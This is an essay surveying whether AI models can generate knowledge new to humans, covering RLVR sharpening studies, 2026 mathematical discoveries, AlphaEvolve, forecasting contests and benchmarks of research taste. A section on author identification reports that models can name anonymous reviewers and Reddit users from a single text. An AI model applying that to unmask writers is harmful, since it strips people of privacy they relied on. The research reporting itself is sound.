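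The obstacle is cost. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, and checking each pair once at a tenth of a cent would cost $500 million. Swanson avoided most of this cost by considering only pairs that shared a middle term. Gwern suspects that the valuable pairs may be the most distant ones, which such shortcuts would miss. Gwern also guesses that background thinking could make a model 20 times as expensive to run, a price few users would pay for an occasional insight.

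Others looked for simpler explanations. Sean Goedecke considers whether models need to do physical experiments, but notes that this would not explain the lack of progress in mathematics. Another possibility is that nobody had yet built the right software around the models. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay doubts that models had failed to produce any insights, and would rather ask whether they can produce and recognise insights as often as human scientists do. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, argues that models that learn from human judgement mostly share existing knowledge, while those trained against the real world can add to it.

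Patel's premise no longer holds. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) collects records of discoveries up to August 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, counts three problems from well-known lists that AI helped to solve that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials, which a counterexample disproved. The discovery of security flaws also accelerated sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six flaws in 2025 and 39 between January and early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of those 39. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, such as the strength of chess engines.

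Some of these results are connections of the kind Patel expected. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, for example, applied algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane. Anthropic's quasi-Riemann proof may be another. Success was still rare in ordinary use. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database in which 1 to 2 per cent of AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded, and in May 2026 a DeepMind system solved nine of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem. These rates fit Gwern's view that new ideas require a lot of wasted search, and they apply to questions that a mathematician had already judged worth asking.

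There is much less evidence that models notice things nobody asked about. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a case that comes close. Mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to find large values of a quantity related to ways of shuffling cards. Its program built huge higher-dimensional cubes, a structure that had gone unnoticed for about 50 years. The mathematicians, not AlphaEvolve, recognised the cubes when they studied the program.

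### Does collective knowledge count as unknown to humans?

The answer depends on what counts as human knowledge, H. If H contains what some person knows or what the written record states, the fish-oil hypothesis was outside it before 1986, assuming Swanson was right that nobody had proposed it. Collective knowledge of this kind therefore counts as unknown to humans, but the lost Erdős solutions don't, because they were already in the written record. Extending H to everything that follows from what people have written would make it too broad, since it would already contain every theorem that follows from the accepted axioms, and no mathematician could ever discover a new one.

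Models can probably hold such knowledge, though nobody has yet isolated a clear example. The hidden-city experiment shows that training can combine scattered facts into one that no document states, but the researchers knew the answer because they had planted it. BrainBench suggests that something similar happens with real papers, but it only scores the models' choices and doesn't identify the regularities behind them, so nobody can check whether neuroscientists already know those regularities.

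Even a confirmed example might not involve a new concept. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley argues that models can produce a lot of knowledge by combining existing concepts, but doubts that one could invent negative numbers if nothing in its training data hinted at them. The claim that fish oil may help with Raynaud's was new, but anyone who knew the words could understand it at once.

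A model might need a new concept if the link between known findings had no name. Suppose hundreds of findings about diet and circulation depended on a property of blood that nobody had identified. A model that predicted those findings well might have to represent the property, which would give it a concept that people lacked. GPT-3.5 did poorly on the nearest test so far, Treutlein and colleagues' task with two unnamed functions. Even that task used functions the model already knew, such as multiplying by three.

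## Does reinforcement learning take models beyond human text?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a language model learn from its own attempts, which was part of how AlphaZero learned. Some researchers think the model gains new abilities this way, while others think it mostly learns to give its best existing answers more often, which they call sharpening.

### How the training works

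Most of the studies in this debate use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, give the formula for an answer's advantage, which measures how far it beats the rest of its group:

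advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It reinforces a wasted step in a right answer as much as the step that solved the problem. Other algorithms differ mainly in what they compare each answer with. PPO, for example, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

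If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the check teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove this and work out how often a group will contain both right and wrong answers. If each of G independent answers is right with probability p, the chance is

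1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

For a success rate of one in 500 and groups of eight, this comes to 1.6 per cent, so the model learns something from the question about once in every 63 visits. At a success rate of one in a billion, it would learn something about once in every 125 million visits.

Common answers also crowd out rare ones. Yao and colleagues show that the expected change in a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability, so training hardly changes a rare token's score. Whenever a different token earns a reward, the rare one becomes slightly less likely.

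Reinforcement learning directly reinforces only the answers that the model samples. An answer it never samples can still become more likely, because the model uses the same weights for every question. Training on algebra, for example, might help it with a geometry problem that it has always failed.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell a new ability from a more reliable old one, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A single batch of k answers gives a noisy estimate, so they sample a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

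pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six ways to choose two. Three of these leave out the correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 500 tries. Its pass@1 is 0.2 per cent, but its pass@1000 is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If training raises the success rate to 50 per cent, pass@1 grows 250-fold, while pass@1000 rises from 86 to 100 per cent. Anyone able to check answers could probably have got the solution by asking the base model 1,000 times, so a huge gain in pass@1 may not mean the model can solve anything new.

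### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They used six sets of maths problems, from primary-school sums to competition questions. The RLVR versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every set after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for maths with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already received some further training.

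The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-7B through 450 steps of GRPO, on 2,000 training questions and 821 similar ones that it did not train on:

| Training steps | Training questions, pass@1 | Training questions, pass@256 | New questions, pass@1 | New questions, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
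| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First-attempt accuracy kept rising throughout training, but the share of questions the model could solve at all slowly fell, even among the questions it was trained on.

On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model did not. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current RLVR stays within the abilities of the base model. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve.

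### Longer training

Researchers at NVIDIA reported a more optimistic result with ProRL, which continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps and takes measures to keep the model's answers varied. They reported that a small model trained this way solved problems its starting model could not. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), four of whose authors had worked on ProRL, tested this again with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of the 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Some of these differences will be due to luck, on questions that either model solves very rarely, but luck should favor each model about equally.

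The results varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model was right 96 per cent of the time on its first attempt and the starting model 12 per cent, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28 per cent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, with 40 per cent to the trained model's 30. The trained model kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle. Of the 48 new successes, 39 were outside maths, which fits the argument in ProRL that base models keep up mainly in fields where they have already had a lot of training.

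Yao and colleagues think each side is right about a different stage of training. At first, a fairly good approach that the model already uses gains probability while all others lose it. Once that probability can rise little further, a rare approach that earns higher rewards can begin to replace the common one. They demonstrate this in a simplified model with a handful of possible actions. A rare approach has no advantage if the common one always passes the check, so RLVR favors new ideas mainly on problems where the old ones fail.

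More training has not been enough so far. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that the model sometimes got worse. The team's next method, BroRL, increases the number of answers sampled instead.

### Problems the starting model never solves

Training on easier problems can help a model solve a harder one. Suppose a problem needs three steps and the model takes each of them one time in 1,000, so it takes all three one time in a billion. If easier problems each need only one of these steps, RLVR can reinforce each step separately. Once each step has a probability of one half, the model solves the hard problem one time in eight.

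Several experiments found growth of this kind. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues used functions that change strings of letters. If one function reverses a word and another doubles each letter, applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The researchers report that models learned new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a cleaner test, because the researchers knew everything in the pre-training data. They pre-trained a network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

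*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines which combinations are hard, using Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned shallow, balanced solutions such as (7 − 2) × (3 + 5) before deep ones, and continued to struggle with solutions nested to the right, such as 2 × (7 − (5 − 3)). After training, they could also solve problems that had more numbers than they had practised on or needed arrangements they had not seen.

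These skills were new to the models but combined parts they already had. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths tests, includes problems that need a different kind of strategy from the training problems. Reinforcement learning greatly improved some individual skills. For example, accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. But accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the model needed a new strategy. In one case where the base model had done unusually well on such problems, training made it worse.

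If a model never succeeds, developers can also give it outside help. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write programs in Q, an unusual language used in finance. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 136 test problems, and ordinary RLVR raised this to 5.0 per cent. RLVR could begin to improve the model because the check gave partial credit to programs that passed some of their tests. The researchers then added two worked examples to half of the training prompts, and reduced that share to zero by the end of training. The model trained this way solved 26.3 per cent of the test problems with no examples in the prompt.

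Cai and colleagues claim to have extended the range of problems a model can solve. Their method first samples up to 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solves. A separate teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the original model trains on the solutions before ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models had risen by 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

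The gain is substantial, but part of it may come from the test conditions. The starting version of Qwen3-8B solved only 23 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems within 256 attempts. In a later study, the base version of the same model solved 68 per cent of the problems from four years of the exam with the same number of attempts. Cai and colleagues' starting models may therefore have had abilities that they did not show in the test, perhaps because of the prompt or a limit on length. With Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR also beat the new method on two of the three sets of problems. The solutions came from a teacher, so the method shows how to pass on knowledge that another model already has, not that a model can discover a strategy by itself.

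### A few decisions

In that later study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined what RLVR changes in a model's answers. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. Training raised the model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

They first tested literal sharpening, by favouring whole answers to which the base model already gave high probability, right or wrong. On easier problems this recovered about 18 per cent of the gain from RLVR, but on the AIME problems it did no better than always taking the base model's most likely next token. Their sampling method only approximates ideal sharpening, and it often ran out of space before giving an answer. Even so, the result suggests that RLVR does more than make the model's likely answers more likely, since the checks supply information about which answers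 are right.

Zhang and colleagues then let the base model choose each token as usual, except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. There, they used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but pass@1 reached 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the trained model's gain.

The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Later token choices mattered more. In one solution, the trained model supplied the word "Wait" after a calculation gave a total of 809, and a question about double counting followed. But a rule that inserted "Wait" at certain points cut pass@1 to 4.5 per cent. Most of the borrowed tokens in the successful solutions that the researchers examined were ordinary changes of wording.

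The combined system solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model and 61.6 per cent for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say the result does not prove that RLVR creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model. The base model presumably has the concept of double-counting, but seems to have lacked a good sense of when to check for it. Knowing when to check is useful, but the concepts involved are familiar.

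### What pass@k can miss

Lucky guesses are a serious problem when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,000 attempts and a chance above 99.9 per cent within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model solved 93.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems within 8,192 attempts, and an earlier ProRL model 83.3 per cent. Both scores are lower than random guessing should achieve, so they are weak evidence of reasoning ability. Guessing also favours the base model, because RLVR makes a model's final answers less varied, which leaves it with fewer different guesses.

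Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On a set of primary-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect at a few hundred attempts, but comparisons at several thousand attempts need problems with longer answers or checks on the reasoning.

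Failure is also hard to interpret. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence bound. Many problems that a base model seems unable to solve may just need more attempts.

A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it could in principle write any text, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish what a model could write in theory from what it will write in a realistic number of attempts. Only the second limit can be tested, and it depends on how many attempts (k) the test allows.

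Pass@k also measures only whether the answer is right, and the written reasoning may not show how the model reached it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks and cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after RLVR than before. A model could therefore learn an unfamiliar method while its text looked ordinary, so comparing its activations before and after training would be a better way to look for such a method.

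### Is a one-in-a-billion idea already knowledge?

A model that writes the key step of a proof once in a billion attempts, and can't tell it from the other attempts, doesn't know that step in any useful sense. Similarly, anyone can open a six-digit combination lock within a million tries, but opening it reliably on the first try requires knowing the code. If training makes the proof step routine, the model has gained knowledge. The information came from the checks, which picked out the successful attempt from all the others.

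A model that learns the code to one lock has learned only a fact. For RLVR to have taught a concept, the model must also do better on problems it has not seen, as many of these models do. For the concept to be new, what the model learned must be more than a short combination of familiar steps. The chance of solving the three-step problem above also starts at one in a billion, but a model that learns to solve it may only have learned to combine three things people already do, so a low starting probability is poor evidence of a new concept.

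Going beyond the base model is also different from going beyond human knowledge. The model that learned Q gained an ability that programmers already had. Conversely, a base model might occasionally write a proof that no mathematician has thought of. If RLVR only made that proof more frequent, it would count as pure sharpening by the pass@k test, but people would still learn something new. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about current methods, their result doesn't show that models are limited to human knowledge.

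### Learning from experience

Taken strictly, the argument from sharpening would also apply to AlphaZero. Its untrained network gave every legal move a similar probability. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, it had about a one in 10⁶² chance of choosing a particular series of 40 moves. Because that chance was not zero, every game AlphaZero later played was already possible before training, yet it clearly learned a great deal.

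Yue and colleagues see important differences between AlphaZero and language models. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and a random series of them is almost always nonsense, so the model must first learn from human text to produce anything worth rewarding. But this training keeps its attempts close to what people write, and most attempts that differ greatly from human writing fail.

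AlphaZero also received useful feedback more consistently. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so neither side always wins. A maths problem's difficulty is fixed, and if it is too hard for the model, every answer fails. AlphaZero also learned from the results of its search at every move, while GRPO assigns one score to an entire answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

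David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data cannot contain discoveries people have yet to make, and that AI systems should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. These systems would act over long periods and get their rewards from measurable effects in the world, rather than from people's opinions of their answers. Yue and colleagues also suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could help models get past the limits reported in their paper.

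The argument is a good reason to expect new knowledge from experience, but not necessarily new concepts. An agent that runs thousands of experiments may find a better alloy using only ideas that chemists already have. The agent also needs to try something unusual, which is where RLVR on language models has had the most trouble.

### From small models to the training runs of 2026

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, which answered exam questions and puzzles in a single attempt without feedback. The longest of Yue and colleagues' experiments described above lasted 450 training steps. The leading companies now train far larger models for longer and on a wider range of tasks, including some where the model uses tools and receives the results as it works.

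Some findings from the small models should carry over to larger ones. For example, GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, whatever the model's size. Small models also allow experiments that are impossible with commercial ones, because researchers can know exactly what was in the pre-training data and sample the base model as often as they like.

The position of the boundary is much less likely to carry over, because a stronger base model will occasionally solve harder problems, so RLVR can begin where a small model would get no reward. The losses may shrink as well. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two 14-billion-weight models each lost only 23 questions, though they gained just 8 and 16. Size may not be the reason, since these models came from different training methods and their starting versions already solved most of the questions.

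Experiments on exam questions can't settle whether RLVR produces ideas that are new to humans, because people already know the answers. The AI proofs of 2026 are better evidence, since they came from systems with this kind of training. But outsiders can't sample the base models behind those systems, so they can't tell whether reinforcement learning supplied the ideas or made ideas that the base models rarely produced common.

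## In which fields could superhuman knowledge be checked?

A field needs to offer four things before anyone can test for superhuman knowledge in it.

1. A truth that does not depend on human opinion. If experts' answers define what is right, a model that knows better than the experts loses marks for it.
2. A measured expert baseline. Good experts have to attempt the same cases under the same conditions, since a model can easily beat students or tired volunteers.
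3. Cases absent from the training text. Otherwise the model may just remember the answer.
4. An advantage that does not come from speed or memory alone. A model that reads a thousand reports in a minute may draw only conclusions that a patient person would have drawn too.

The table gives a rough score for eight fields.

| Field | Truth apart from opinion | Expert baseline | Unseen cases | Advantage apart from speed and memory |
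|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, results of games | Yes, ratings | Yes, new positions | Partly; the network plays well even without search |
| Mathematics | Yes, a computer can check proofs | Yes, problems that experts have failed to solve | Yes, open problems | Possible, but a proof may only combine old results |
| Program optimisation | Yes, anyone can run the program | Yes, the best human program | Yes, new tasks | Unclear, because models try many more versions |
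| Forecasting | Yes, events | Yes, but scores are noisy | Yes, the future | Unclear, because systems search the news and copy markets |
| Laboratory science | Yes, but experiments are slow | Partly, small groups of experts | Yes, unpublished results | Possible |
| Medicine | Partly; many diagnoses are themselves opinions | Yes, doctors | Partly, private records | Yes, where doctors do no better than chance |
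| Inferring facts about authors | Yes, if records show who wrote what | Hard to set, since nobody knows thousands of writers | Yes, private texts | Doubtful; it depends on having read the author |
| Taste and ethics | No | Only agreement between people | Yes | Nobody can measure it |

### Why a better score is not enough

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a person gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and a model 99 per cent. The person completes the whole task 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰) and the model 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). The two could have exactly the same concepts and differ this much only because the model makes fewer slips.

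Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by giving the experts more time, a library and as many attempts as the model gets. If the model still scores higher, knowledge becomes a more likely cause, but researchers can't tell from the score which knowledge made the difference. To isolate a concept, they have to find it in the activations or put it into words, and then show that the results get worse without it.

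A model can also hold a concept unknown to humans and still score lower than experts overall. It might be bad at reading doctors' notes but recognise one kind of tumour that no radiologist can see, and an average over all patients would hide this. Cases that every expert gets wrong and the model gets right are therefore more informative than the overall score. BrainBench results hint at such cases, because the questions that were hard for models were mostly not the ones that were hard for neuroscientists.

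### Choosing experiments

In one of the most careful comparisons outside mathematics, *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose AI research experiments when somebody else does the programming. They wrote eight new tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept the details secret so that no solutions could end up in a model's training text. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

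The human baseline came from 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent four to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two people attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in choosing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task was used as the baseline.

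Jaffe and Sherburn scored each model by its compute multiplier, which is 2 if the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result that the model reached in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the tasks differ so much. The lead is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The study compared the best human attempt with the average of the model's runs, which favours the humans, if anything. But only three people on average attempted each task, which is a small sample of the profession.

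Some of the lead may come from speed, because the 40-hour limit covered only the experiments and the model could write as much reasoning as it liked between them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer, its multiplier rose by 38 per cent, although that could have been chance. The tasks also gave unusually clear feedback. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. The people showed better judgement about which improvements were real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

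Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a language model with web access sort 540 final submissions, from 18 models, into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe.
- *Composed* ones put published parts together.
- *Modified* ones changed the structure of a part.
- *Invented* ones contained a part that does not exist in the literature.

No submission was classed as Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Of the human experts' submissions, 20 per cent were Tuned, 72 per cent Composed and 8 per cent Modified, so none of those were Invented either.

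This is good evidence that the models won without new methods, but it doesn't rule out new concepts. Anyone could play the moves AlphaZero makes, but people lacked a sense of when to play them. A model could similarly choose among published techniques using an idea that researchers don't have of what will work. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing this when they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between a baseline that assumes the score will stay the same and the limit set by random variation. So far, TasteVal shows only better performance. To find out whether the models' predictions draw on anything new, experts would have to predict the same scores, and someone would then have to work out what in the model produces the better predictions.

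### Programs that anyone can run

A program's speed and correctness are among the easiest things to check. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026), AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, which were then evaluated with hidden tests. Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of the 100 tasks. The score doesn't show whether an improvement came from a new idea or from hours of tuning, but people can find out by reading the programs.

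AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that found the cubes in the card-shuffling problem, has produced the best-known results of this kind. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. In 2025, DeepMind announced that the system had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 49.

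Anyone can confirm the new method by expanding its 48 products and comparing the result with the 16 correct entries. The saving grows when a program splits a large table into a 4 × 4 grid of smaller tables, then splits each of those the same way. Multiplying two 256 × 256 tables takes four levels of splitting, so the new method needs 48⁴ multiplications (about 5.3 million), compared with 49⁴ (about 5.8 million) for a method with 49 products.

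Checking that the result was new took more care. Readers soon pointed out that a method Abraham Waksman published in 1970 multiplies 4 × 4 tables with only 46 multiplications. Waksman's method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of tables, so it can't be repeated at each level as Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's method therefore did improve on the record that matters for large tables, but it didn't beat every known method for 4 × 4 tables.

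AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. DeepMind reported that the rule had freed an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The rule is a short formula that compares the resources a job needs with those a machine has left, and engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it.

In both cases, the knowledge is written out as a program, so it has already been isolated. On the scale of novelty used for concepts, the results are new algorithms, because they are short combinations of familiar operations. They don't show that the language model held the knowledge beforehand, since the few versions that worked were picked out by testing a great many. To attribute the knowledge to the model, researchers would have to show that the model uses the same idea on other problems without the search.

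### Forecasting

Forecasting does well on the first three conditions. Events show who was right, nobody can have read about them in advance, and tournaments record how well the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, perform. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

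The institute warned that its superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment for different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*. One of its examples is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when traders increasingly bet that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their predictions and were right, while a system that followed the market would have been wrong.

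With each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so it matters a great deal how closely the systems follow the market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating that price. On the benchmark's index, always answering "50 per cent" scores 50, and copying the price scores 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is less than they would have scored by copying it.

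Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, Cassi's AI system and the superforecasters were significantly more accurate. That standard is reasonable for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis, so both may consistently beat the price. A price pools the knowledge of many traders, so a forecaster who keeps beating it probably either knows something they don't or has seen later news.

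The forecasting site Metaculus runs its own contests between people and bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

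A lead of 0.26 points is therefore like giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.2 per cent when the bots gave it 60. Luck could easily explain a gap that small. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth places in late August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

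These contests need many questions to detect a small advantage. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring tournament, in which the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, but the confidence interval extended about 3.6 points either way. At that level of noise, it would take more than 800 questions to distinguish a 1.25-point lead from luck.

AI systems currently forecast roughly as well as people, and nobody has isolated a concept behind their performance. Forecasting may also be a poor place to look for one. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh the reasoning. Even if the system became much better than any person, its advantage might come from how these parts work together, in which case no single network's activations would contain it.

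### Inferring facts about authors

Language models can infer a lot about people from what they write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for this way of turning at junctions. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and had nine models guess up to eight attributes of each user, such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and it did the work 240 times as fast as people would, at about a hundredth of the cost.

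However, the researchers' own judgements were used as the correct answers. If GPT-4 had correctly inferred an age that they got wrong, it would have been marked wrong, and attributes that no person could infer were never tested. The study could show that a model was nearly as good as people and much faster, but it could hardly show that it was better. One result suggests that GPT-4 may have been better in some cases. People had needed the names of the discussion groups to work out 51 of the answers, and GPT-4 got many of these from the comments alone.

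A newer study checked models' answers against a much better source of truth, the records of who wrote each text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access or list of candidates. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had ever been public. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had ethical approval to use the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time.

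Very few people, if any, could do that. But the fourth condition is a problem, because the models did well mainly on writers whose other work they had probably read. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92 per cent of stories by writers it said it knew well, and fewer than 2 per cent of texts by writers it said it didn't know at all. Fable 5.2 was right 88 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, and 89 per cent at maximum effort, on Reddit users it rated very familiar. Extra effort raised its accuracy from 8 to 38 per cent on those it rated only a little familiar. Desai and colleagues compare this to the way longer reasoning helps models recall rare facts. A fairer test of skill would give human editors a large sample of each candidate's writing and plenty of time.

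Memory can't be the whole explanation, since the texts were new. To recognise a person in an unfamiliar text, a model must represent what stays the same when that person writes about different things, and this could include cues that nobody has named. So far, the cues that models cite are of familiar kinds. When Desai and colleagues asked models which company's AI had written a text, the three best were right for about 98 per cent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They cited habits such as Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's missing commas before "and". Most readers had probably never noticed these habits, but any copy editor has the concepts to describe them.

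The cues that models cite when they identify an author may not be the ones they use. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added by a different method, and a model asked about an author may also give the kind of reason that people give. Author identification therefore provides about as much evidence of an unknown concept as forecasting does. Models perform impressively at both, but nobody has isolated what produces the performance.

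### Taste and ethics

Some tests of judgement use human agreement as the standard. Anthropic built one called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and scored models by how often they preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. Anthropic estimated that researchers would agree with the benchmark 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent at its highest reasoning effort. This method can show whether a model has learned what researchers value, but it can't detect judgement better than theirs. If the researchers' consensus were wrong about one pair in five, a model with perfect judgement would score only 80 per cent.

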